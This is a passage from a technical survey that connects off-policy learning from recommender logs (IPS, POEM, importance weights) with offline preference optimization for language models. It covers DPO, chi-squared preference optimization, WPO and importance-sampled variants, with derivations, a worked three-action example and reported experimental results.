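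A mismatch can also help by accident. If the reference policy gives C a probability of 0.0001 and moves the rest of C's share to B, C ends up at about 1% and the true value rises to 0.55. A reference model that rarely writes bad responses helps keep their probability low even when they are overrated, regardless of who or what wrote the data.

One remedy is to estimate the logging policy from the log. London and Sandler first fit a policy to the logged actions, ignoring the rewards, and then use its parameters in place of $\theta_0$. On CIFAR-100 the average reward fell only from 0.555 to 0.546, and the variant with logarithms stayed at 0.614. The conditions were favorable, because the fitted policy had the same form as the true one and the importance weights still used the true propensities. Rafailov and colleagues similarly train a substitute reference on preferred responses, but this skews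 it toward what raters liked.

Results on real logs are less encouraging. When Ma and colleagues fitted a model to imitate Criteo's logging policy as closely as they could, a KL divergence of 0.40 remained, and a more complex model reduced it only to 0.35. They concluded that the real system had used information missing from the published data. A substitute for an unknown language model, or for a pool of several, could easily have similar errors.

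The supervised term is more adaptable than the KL penalty here. If the pessimistic problem compares the new policy with $\mu$ instead of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the same algebra produces a supervised loss on responses from $\mu$. Developers can compute that loss from the logged responses without knowing their propensities. DPO with this term anchors the new policy to both the reference model, through the ratios in the DPO loss, and the model that generated the data, through the supervised loss.

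### Design choices in offline preference learning

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyzes the reference policy separately from the source of the data. It studies a family of methods that compute the same difference of log ratios as DPO but may use a different loss function or a different policy in the denominator. Its theorem bounds how far the trained policy is from a target policy that minimizes the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, this target is the KL solution for the true rewards.

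The policy in the denominator affects the bound indirectly, by changing the target and whether the model can represent it. The source of the data enters through a coverage condition, which requires the squared reward error on responses the target policy would generate to be at most a constant times the squared error on responses in the dataset. A bounded ratio of probabilities is sufficient for this but not necessary. If rewards depend on a modest number of features, a dataset can cover a response it does not contain by including others with similar features.

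The bound also depends on how strongly the loss function curves. DPO's logistic loss flattens out as the gap between two responses grows, so large gaps of very different sizes have nearly the same loss. A squared loss, $(\beta z - 1)^2$ for a log-ratio gap of $z$ in favor of the preferred response, curves equally everywhere and penalizes gaps larger than $1/\beta$. If C's only pair was a win over A and $\beta$ is 0.5, the squared loss is lowest when C's odds against A have risen from 1:70 to about 1:9.5, while the logistic loss keeps falling as the odds rise further.

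Agarwal and colleagues compared the logistic and squared losses on a standard Reddit summarization task, using a model with 770 million parameters and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. They trained with each loss twice, once with the reference model in the denominator and once with a uniform policy, which removes the reference from the loss. Both logistic versions, one of which is DPO, peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed. Both squared-loss versions improved at a similar rate and stayed stable. At the end of training, the average log-ratio gap was about 73 for the logistic loss and below 5 for the squared loss.

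Keeping the reference gave a small but consistent advantage with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, it made no clear difference to how the summaries compared with the initial model's. When the two logistic versions were compared directly, the judge slightly preferred the one without the reference early on and strongly preferred the one with it (DPO) after about 5,000 steps, but by then both had become poor. These results come from one task, one fairly small model and an automated judge. Still, they fit the derivation, because the reference in DPO's loss did not keep the model near its starting point once training had gone on too long.

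In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, a supervised term and early stopping both restrict which policies training can reach. Using a supervised term that pulls toward the reference assumes that the target policy is close to it, and they suggest that making the term favor preferred responses could make this assumption easier to satisfy. Stopping gradient descent early corresponds to limiting the squared distance between the model's parameters and their starting values. Because DPO training normally starts from the reference model, a short run has roughly the same effect as London and Sandler's penalty, with the reference in place of the logging policy.

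## Chi-squared preference optimization and the variance penalty of counterfactual learning

The IPS estimate gets noisier as a policy diverges from the one that produced the log, so choosing the policy with the highest estimate tends to select one whose value can barely be measured from the log. To counter this, Swaminathan and Joachims subtracted a measure of the noise from each policy's estimate. Nine years later, Huang and colleagues changed one line of DPO to penalize nearly the same quantity in language models.

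### A penalty for noisy estimates

For each record, let $u_i = r_i \min(M, w_i)$ be the reward times the importance weight, with the weight capped at $M$. Let $\bar u$ be the average of these numbers and $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(u)$ their sample variance. The algorithm of Swaminathan and Joachims, POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models), maximizes

$$\bar u - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(u)}{n}}.$$

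The first term is the capped IPS estimate, and the second is $\lambda$ times its standard error. The objective comes from a lower bound on the true value. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, every policy in the class satisfies

$$V(\pi) \ge \bar u - \sqrt{\frac{18\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(u)\,Q}{n}} - \frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1},$$

where $Q$ grows with the richness of the policy class and with the confidence required. Choosing the policy with the best lower bound is a form of pessimism.

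The constants are far too large to use directly. At 95% confidence, the two deductions for "always B" in the A/B/C log total more than 3, although no reward exceeds 1. In practice, $\lambda$ is therefore a tuning parameter, which Swaminathan and Joachims chose by computing plain IPS estimates on a held-out quarter of the log.

The penalty works as intended in the small example. Suppose every A record earned 0.5 and every B record 0.6. The standard error is 0.03 for "always A", 0.09 for "always B" and 1.0 for "always C". With $\lambda = 1$, the penalized scores are 0.47, 0.51 and 0, so the operator picks B. Any $\lambda$ between about 0.44 and 1.6 leads to the same choice.

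Ordinary stochastic gradient descent does not apply to this objective because the square root of a variance is not a sum over records. POEM replaces the penalty with an upper bound built from $\sum u_i$ and $\sum u_i^2$ that equals the true penalty at the current parameters, and recomputes the bound after each pass through the data.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four datasets in which the action is a set of labels and the loss is the number of wrong labels. They trained the logging policy on 5% of the data. On TMC, which has 22 possible labels, that policy got 3.45 labels wrong per example, capped IPS got 2.81 wrong and POEM got 2.20 wrong. A model trained on all the correct labels got 1.19 wrong. POEM's advantage over IPS was statistically significant on all four datasets but sometimes tiny (0.918 against 0.921 on LYRL). It also depended on randomness in the log. When the researchers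 made the logging policy nearly deterministic, POEM did no better than that policy's most likely predictions. Later tests were less favorable. In London and Sandler's CIFAR-100 experiment, the policy trained with the variance penalty performed worse than the logging policy.

### Variance, coverage and chi-squared distance

The link to language models rests on a short calculation. For a given context, the mean squared importance weight under the logging policy is

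$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[w^2] = \sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)^2}{\mu(a \mid x)^2} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)} = \mathcal{C}^\pi,$$

which is the coverage number. The weights average 1, so their variance is $\mathcal{C}^\pi - 1$. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared distance of the weights from 1, which is the same thing:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[(w-1)^2\big] = \mathcal{C}^\pi - 1.$$

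If every reward were 1, the variance of one uncapped IPS term would be exactly this divergence. In general it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(wr) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2r^2] - V(\pi)^2,$$

so the rewards matter too, and here the two penalties part. Suppose C's only record had earned 0 instead of 1. All of the terms $u_i$ for "always C" would then be 0, and so would their sample variance, while the coverage number would still be 100. The same happens if C never appears in the log, which has a 37% chance of occurring in 100 draws. POEM's penalty is itself an estimate, and it can miss exactly the responses about which the log says least. With rewards that are never negative this does little harm, because a policy that avoids all the recorded actions also gets the worst possible value estimate.

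The penalties also differ in shape, since POEM subtracts a square root and Huang and colleagues subtract the divergence itself. This matters less than it seems to. For any positive $\beta$ and any error size $\varepsilon$,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^\pi} \le \tfrac12\left(\beta\,\mathcal{C}^\pi + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}\right),$$

so a penalty proportional to the coverage number can cover an error that grows with its square root, at the price of a constant.

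A recommender method can penalize the coverage number directly, because the operator knows the propensities and can sum over all the items. Bakker, Gupta and Oosterhuis (2024), in *A Simpler Alternative to Variational Regularized Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, did so by subtracting a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^\pi/n}$ from the IPS estimate. They had first tried to reproduce the reported gains of a 2018 method by Wu and Wang, which approximates the same divergence with two neural networks trained against each other. They could not, and on synthetic data with 25 actions the method did significantly worse than the logging policy. The direct penalty did much better, but it only matched plain IPS, as did the variance penalty of Swaminathan and Joachims. The correspondence between the penalties is therefore mathematically exact, but there is little evidence that a chi-squared penalty helps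 recommenders.

Chi-squared preference optimization still draws directly on counterfactual learning. Huang and colleagues credit a contextual bandit method by Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, which penalizes the average of $1/\mu(a \mid x)$ under the new policy. For the logging policy, that average equals the number of possible actions, which is 3 in the A/B/C log but, for a language model, is the number of texts it could write. Replacing the 1 in the numerator with $\pi(a \mid x)$ makes the average for the logging policy 1, regardless of the number of actions.

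### Why KL divergence is the wrong measure of risk

A reward model learns from responses that the reference policy wrote, and its average error there may be small. What matters after training is its error on responses from the new policy. Let $e(x,a)$ be the error on a response and suppose, as Huang and colleagues do, that the reference policy produced the data. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

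$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]} = \sqrt{\mathcal{C}^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

The coverage number therefore limits how much the error can grow when moving from one policy to the other. KL divergence gives no such limit. A language model has a great many responses with a reference probability as low as one in a million. If a new policy produces one of them 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the KL divergence is only about 1.1, but the coverage number is about 10,000, so the average error could be 100 times larger than on the training data.

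Huang and colleagues accordingly maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(x,a)] - \beta\,D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\chi^2} = \tfrac12\,\chi^2 .$$

### The new link function

DPO works because one can read the reward off the best policy. The same trick works for a whole family of penalties of the form $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(z)]$, where $z = \pi(a \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)$ and $f$ is convex. At the best policy, provided that no probability is zero,

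$$r(x,a) = \beta f'(z) + Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt. KL divergence corresponds to $f(z) = z\log z$, which gives the logarithm in DPO plus a constant. For the mixed penalty, $f(z) = \frac12(z-1)^2 + z\log z$, and the derivative is

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z .$$

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\left[\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(a_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+ \mid x)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(a_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_- \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)\right].$$

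The clip limits the gap to the range $[-2R, 2R]$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. The only other difference from DPO is the extra $z$ in the link function.

Even with a chi-squared penalty, the method needs the KL term to recover rewards from the policy. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, each ratio in the A/B/C log is $1 + (\hat r - 0.534)/\beta$, where 0.534 is the reference policy's estimated value, as long as none of these ratios is negative. At $\beta = 0.02$ the formula gives A a ratio of −0.7, so the best policy gives A zero probability. Any estimated reward for A below about 0.547 leads to that same policy, so A's reward cannot be recovered from it. The KL term prevents this because the slope of its logarithm becomes infinite at zero, which keeps every response's probability positive. In theory, the KL term can have any positive weight, however small.

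To find the policy for a given reward, one has to invert $\phi$. If $z + \log z = t$, then $z e^z = e^t$. The Lambert function $W$ is defined as the solution of $W(y)\,e^{W(y)} = y$, so $z = W(e^t)$ and

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\; W\!\left(\exp\frac{r(x,a) - Z(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z(x)$ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. (A Lambert function turns up again in the training of reasoning models.) For $t$ above 1, $W(e^t)$ lies between $t/2$ and $t$. For low values of $t$ it behaves like $e^t$. Responses with low rewards therefore lose probability about as fast as under KL, while those with high rewards gain it only linearly.

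This gives a firm limit on the probability ratio. The ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so at least one response has a ratio of at most 1, and there $\phi$ is at most 1. Rewards differ by no more than $R$, so $\phi$ is at most $1 + R/\beta$ for every response. Where the ratio exceeds 1 its logarithm is positive, and the ratio itself must be smaller still:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}.$$

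Under KL alone, the corresponding limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, χPO can make a response at most 11 times as likely as before, while DPO can make it up to 22,026 times as likely.

### The A/B/C log under the new penalty

With the same estimated rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, the two penalties lead to very different policies.

| | Reference policy | KL solution | Mixed solution |
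|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.70 | 0.235 | 0.572 |
| Probability of B | 0.29 | 0.265 | 0.386 |
| Probability of C | 0.01 | 0.499 | 0.042 |
| Coverage number | 1 | 25 | 1.16 |
| True value | 0.528 | 0.48 | 0.534 |

C's probability still rises because C still has the highest estimate, but it only reaches about 4%. The resulting policy is slightly better than the one that generated the log.

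Since the mixed penalty is stronger at equal $\beta$, it is fairer to compare the two penalties at their best values of $\beta$. The true value under KL never exceeds about 0.531, while under the mixed penalty it reaches about 0.549 at $\beta$ near 0.02. The policy at that point is not very cautious, since it gives C a probability of 20%, but it gives B 69%. No $\beta$ produces such a policy under KL.

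When the data are pairs instead of scores, the clip also matters. If C's only pair was a win over A, the χPO loss for that pair stops falling once the gap in $\phi$ reaches 20 (with $\beta = 0.1$ and $R = 1$), whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If A and B keep their relative odds, the χPO loss stops falling when C's probability is about 0.18, which is worse than the result with scores but far from 1.

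The mixed penalty also works on the four-response example where DPO with a supervised term fails. With the same wrong reward function and the same $\beta$, it gives the worthless response less than 3% of the probability instead of roughly half, and gives the safe response about 92%.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\pi^*$ at once and up to constant factors,

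$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \beta\,\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*} \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{V_{\max}^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent, and $V_{\max}$ bounds the reward gaps those policies imply. The theorem assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the response pairs come from the reference policy, and that the model can represent the best policy for the mixed objective under the true rewards.

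The trained policy falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most the sum of three terms: the error in estimating the value of $\pi^*$ from the data, the loss due to caution, and the remaining overoptimization. With the best $\beta$ for a given $\pi^*$, only the first term matters, and the number of pairs needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the value of $\pi^*$ grows as $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}/\epsilon^2$. This is a single-policy guarantee because it depends only on the coverage of the target policy. An all-policy guarantee depends instead on the largest coverage number of any policy in the class.

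The proof shows where the difference comes from. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical error of the fitted reward gaps on pairs from the reference policy. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most

$$\Big(\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}} + \beta\,\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}\Big) + \Big(\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}} - \beta\,\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}\Big).$$

The second bracket depends on the coverage of the trained policy, which is unknown in advance. However large that coverage is, the bracket is at most $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, because the penalty grows faster with coverage than the error does. Without the penalty, $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}}$ would remain, and it could be bounded only by using the largest coverage of any policy in the class.

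For a language model, the strength of the guarantee depends on how good the policies covered by the data are. A policy that always writes one particular response has a coverage number of one over that response's probability, which is enormous for text of ordinary length. A more useful target is a policy that writes only the best tenth of what the reference model would write, which has a coverage number of 10. Given enough pairs, the theorem guarantees a model about as good as that policy.

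The constants are also large. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 7 when rewards have a range of 1 and about 22,000 when they have a range of 5. Huang and colleagues regard it as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Once one response beats another almost every time, comparisons carry little information about the size of the reward gap.

They also analyze a two-step version, which fits a reward model and then optimizes a chi-squared penalty directly. It doesn't infer rewards from a policy, so it needs neither the KL term nor $V_{\max}$. It replaces the ratio $z$ in the penalty with $z/(1+\eta z)$, which never exceeds $1/\eta$. Much like the cap on importance weights in POEM, this bound keeps a few very large ratios from dominating an average over a finite set of prompts.

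### Results on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the outputs against the dataset's summaries on 512 prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs, with standard errors.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
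| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting, one pass with $\beta = 0.05$, the two methods perform practically equally. With longer training or a weaker penalty, DPO collapses and χPO mostly does not. The experiment therefore supports the claim that χPO resists overoptimization, but it gives little reason to expect a better model from χPO when DPO is well tuned. DPO peaked after about half a pass, so stopping early would have avoided much of its decline. χPO's resistance to bad settings is still useful when developers cannot reliably measure true quality and so cannot tell when to stop.

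The method in the table is a modified version of the one in the theorem. Large probability ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used the link $z^{\alpha} + \gamma\log z$ and picked $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ from a small grid, an extra round of tuning that DPO did not get. Five of the six listed settings appear to use $\alpha = 1/4$, which corresponds to a divergence intermediate between KL and chi-squared. With this $\alpha$, the limit on the probability ratio grows with the fourth power of $1/\beta$ instead of linearly. The researchers state that this divergence also has a single-policy guarantee, with a slower rate, but they do not write out the proof.

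Response length probably explains the instability. For a 500-token response, a 1% rise in the probability of each token gives a value of about 5 under DPO's logarithm and 150 under the χPO link. With $\alpha = 1/4$ and $\gamma = 1$, the value is about 8.4. A recommender that picks one garment out of 80 can use a chi-squared penalty unmodified, but with long texts, very small changes in the model use up all the divergence the penalty allows.

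### Choosing β, and preferences that no reward explains

The best $\beta$ in the theorem depends on the coverage number of the target policy, and nobody knows the best target or its coverage beforehand. Huang and colleagues write that it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from data. A safe default is to shrink $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The guarantee then holds for every target at once, but the shortfall grows with $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$ rather than its square root.

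POEM has the same difficulty with $\lambda$, but there is a better way to choose its value. If a recommender log includes propensities, held-out records can give an unbiased estimate of how well each candidate setting performs, though the estimate is again noisiest for the policies that differ most from the logging policy. Public preference datasets seldom record propensities, so developers rely on a judging model or new human ratings instead.

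If preferences need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, no choice of $\beta$ gives a single-policy guarantee. Real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of rewards reproduces that. A natural goal is then the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Huang and colleagues construct two problems that differ only in the true preferences. In both, some minimax winner gives every response at most twice its probability under the reference policy, so the data cover that winner very well. Yet for every algorithm and every amount of data, the expected error on at least one of the two problems is at least 1/8, on a scale from 0 to 2. Establishing that a policy is hard to beat requires data on the responses that might beat it, and the dataset may not include them.

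An iterated version of χPO, in which the model plays against itself, has a guarantee under an intermediate condition on data coverage. The data must contain a nearly best reply to each policy but need not cover every policy.

### Later methods

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the link function but replaces the usual log loss with the squared error $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the model's predicted chance that the first response wins and $y$ is the label (1 or 0). The log loss has no upper limit, so one wrong label can have a very large effect, whereas the squared error never exceeds 1. If an adversary controls a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels, the shortfall in the paper's theorem gains a term proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and still depends on the coverage of the target policy alone.

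The method also handles labels flipped at random to protect the raters' privacy. Corruption does more damage when it happens after the flipping than before, because the correction for the flips also magnifies the effect of the corrupted labels.

In a small test on 1,697 synthetic questions about personal finance, Zhou and colleagues tuned GPT-2 Large with 10% corruption and a privacy setting that flips about 38% of labels. When the corruption came first, the new loss won 67.0% of comparisons with the supervised model and χPO won 64.2%. In the reverse order, they won 60.0% and 59.8%. Because both methods use the chi-squared penalty, the test does not measure the penalty's effect.

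Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, keep KL divergence and use a supervised term to provide pessimism. They add a length penalty to discourage padded answers and a noise variable for each preference pair. When the model's predicted preference contradicts a label strongly enough, the noise variable stops the pair's influence on training from growing, so a mislabeled pair cannot dominate. Without the length and noise terms, the method reduces to DPO with a supervised loss, so it inherits the weakness that Huang and colleagues found in that approach when the set of possible reward functions is not convex.

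## Importance weights on logged recommendations and on preference pairs

The KL and chi-squared penalties keep importance weights small by holding the new policy near the old one. The alternative is to let the new policy move further away and multiply its updates by the weights, so that logged actions count in proportion to how often the new policy would choose them. Recommender researchers have long used this approach, and two recent methods put similar weights on preference pairs.

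### Weighted updates from a recommender log

Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the IPS estimate is

$$\nabla \hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\, r_i\,\nabla\log\pi(a_i \mid x_i).$$

Without the importance weights $w_i$, this is the update of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its reward. REINFORCE assumes that the current policy chose the actions. Here an older policy chose them, and the weights correct for the difference.

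Operators usually limit the weights, for example by replacing any propensity below a threshold $\tau$ with $\tau$. Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, work out which action such an objective prefers when the log is unlimited. It is the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{\mu(a \mid x)}{\max\{\mu(a \mid x),\,\tau\}}\; r(x,a).$$

Common actions keep their full reward, while the reward of an action below the threshold $\tau$ is multiplied by $\mu/\tau$. In the A/B/C log with $\tau = 0.1$, C would rank below B even if C always earned 1, and more data would not change the ranking.

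Softer limits can also distort the choice between common actions. Exponential smoothing divides by $\mu^\alpha$ instead of $\mu$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, it selects the action with the highest $r\,\mu^{1-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, A scores 0.42 and B scores 0.32, so the method selects A. It selects B only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.79.

If the log has no propensities, the operator can train a model $\hat\mu$ to predict the logged action from the context and divide by its output. With unlimited data, the estimate then converges to

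$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,r(x,a)\,\frac{\mu(a \mid x)}{\hat\mu(a \mid x)},$$

so the relative error of $\hat\mu$ is what counts. If $\hat\mu$ gives C a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.01, the value of "always C" appears to be 0.8 and beats B's 0.6. The same absolute error for A would change its estimate by less than 1%.

Chen, Beutel and colleagues at Google (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, used estimated propensities on YouTube, where the policy chose among millions of videos and the logs came from several earlier systems. To estimate the propensities, they added a second output to the network that encodes a user's history and trained this output to predict what those systems had shown. They blocked its gradients from the shared part of the network so that this training would not interfere with the new policy. They weighted each update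 by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the estimated propensity, up to a cap. An exact correction for a recommendation late in a user's history would also need the ratios of all earlier recommendations, but they dropped these, accepting some bias to reduce the variance.

### The role of a weight on a preference pair

Weights matter less in DPO than in IPS. Without them, IPS estimates the value of the wrong policy. Unweighted DPO avoids this problem given unlimited data, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the language model can represent the KL solution for the true rewards. At that solution, the predicted probability that one response beats another is correct for every pair, so each pair's expected gradient is zero. It stays zero when multiplied by a weight, provided that the weight does not depend on which response won.

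In practice, data are limited, models cannot fit every pair, and training stops early, so the weights determine which pairs the model fits well and which errors remain.

### Weighted preference optimization

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a thought experiment. Suppose the current model writes two responses to a prompt from the dataset. If the dataset contains that pair, we keep it with the dataset's label, and otherwise we discard it. If we repeated this indefinitely, each labeled pair would appear in proportion to $\pi(a_+ \mid x)\,\pi(a_- \mid x)$. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) gets the same effect without generating any responses, by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by those two probabilities.

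WPO's weight has no propensity in the denominator, so it is not an importance weight. The thought experiment resamples from a fixed list of pairs and does not account for how they got onto the list. WPO therefore works when nobody knows which models wrote the responses, but it cannot correct for the logging policy's influence on which responses the list contains.

The raw probabilities are unusable for long texts. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.6, the probability of the whole response is below $10^{-44}$. WPO instead uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.6 here. It makes one more adjustment because models are more confident on some prompts than on others, which would give some of a model's own responses much higher weights than others. For a response $y$ with $m$ tokens, the final weight is

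$$q(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x,y_{<j})}{\sum_v \pi(v \mid x,y_{<j})^2}\right),$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all possible next tokens $v$. That sum is the probability that a token drawn from the model would have on average. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.38 and their adjusted values are 1.32, 0.79 and 0.53. WPO multiplies each pair's loss by $q(x,a_+)\,q(x,a_-)$ and treats the weights as constants when computing gradients. There is no cap, since averaging over tokens already keeps the weights in a narrow range.

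Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 63,000 pairs of responses written by other models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length. The DPO and WPO figures are averages over five runs.

| Starting model | Before tuning | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 20.6% | 24.4% |
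| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% | 28.2% | 33.8% |

The adjustment for confidence accounts for more than half of the gain on Mistral, where WPO without it reached 22.0%. When the researchers trained Mistral for five passes through the data, DPO's performance fell sharply after the second pass, while WPO's held steady.

If the gain comes from correcting a mismatch, it should shrink when the data include the model's own responses. A second dataset had six candidate responses for each prompt, five from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo. On this dataset, WPO's lead over DPO fell from 5.6 points to 1.6 on Llama but rose from 3.8 to 4.1 on Mistral, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed. Llama trained on the mixed data also scored lower on the GSM8K math word problems after WPO (66.7%) than after DPO (75.1%).

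Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method. Weighting by the preferred response alone did worse, in most settings even worse than DPO. The researchers conclude that it matters more for the rejected response than for the preferred one to be something the model would write. Another possible reason follows from the algebra. A one-sided weight, unlike the full weight, depends on which response won, so it moves the optimum. With only the rejected response's weight, the fitted reward gap between $a$ and $b$ is the true gap plus $\log q(x,b) - \log q(x,a)$, which lowers the relative reward of responses the model already tends to write. With only the preferred response's weight, the added term has the opposite sign and reinforces the model's existing tendencies.

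### Importance-sampled direct alignment

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use a true importance ratio in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They first examine why DPO restrains a model so poorly once it has moved away from the reference policy. Let $\rho$ be the difference of log ratios inside the DPO loss, before multiplication by $\beta$. When $\rho$ is close to zero, as it is near the start of training, the loss is approximately a constant plus a term in $-\rho$ that rewards fitting the preferences and a term in $\rho^2$ that acts as a penalty. If the current model wrote the responses, the average gradient of $\rho^2$ is proportional to the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the reference policy wrote them, this holds only while the two policies are close. In a small example with four actions, the penalty's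 gradient pointed against the KL gradient when $\beta$ was low.

The remedy is to multiply each pair's loss by

$$w(x,a_+,a_-) = \min\left\{\frac{\pi(a_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+ \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_- \mid x)},\;\epsilon\right\}.$$

The published formula has a maximum where the text describes a cap. Without the cap, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the DPO loss on fresh responses from the new model, and the penalty again has the correct gradient. This holds if both responses were sampled from the reference policy and that policy gives nonzero probability to every response the new model can produce.

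An unbiased estimate does not protect against a response like C. Suppose C's only pair is a win over A, and the policy has reached the KL solution for the A/B/C log, where C has a probability of about 0.5. The uncapped weight of the C–A pair is then about 17, while that of an A–B pair is 0.31. Correcting for a policy that writes C half the time requires a lot of data about C, but the log has only one pair, so the correction relies even more heavily on that pair.

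The experiments nevertheless show less overoptimization, probably because weights mostly fall during training. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio declined, which means the model was making many of the dataset's responses less likely. Pairs with small weights stop influencing the model, so it gradually stops changing on its own. On Reddit summaries with a weak penalty, the weighted method settled at a KL divergence of about 30, while most of the competing methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined.

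The best cap was also very low, at $\epsilon = e$, or about 2.7. With it, the model won roughly 92% of comparisons with the reference summaries, according to the reward model that had supplied the labels. A pair of 50-token responses reaches this cap when the model raises the probability of each token by 1%. All pairs above the cap count equally, so the weighting mainly suppresses pairs that the model has made less likely.

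On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this method won 74.0% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, with a GPT-4-series model as the judge. DPO won 71.1%, χPO 67.2%, and DPO with a supervised term 66.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, after training on UltraFeedback, χPO scored 6.9%, the weighted method 6.3%, and DPO 5.8%. UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, so $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is not the true importance weight there.

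### Whole responses and single tokens

The cap is low because the token ratios multiply together over a response. If a 200-token response has a ratio of 1.05 at every token, its weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000.

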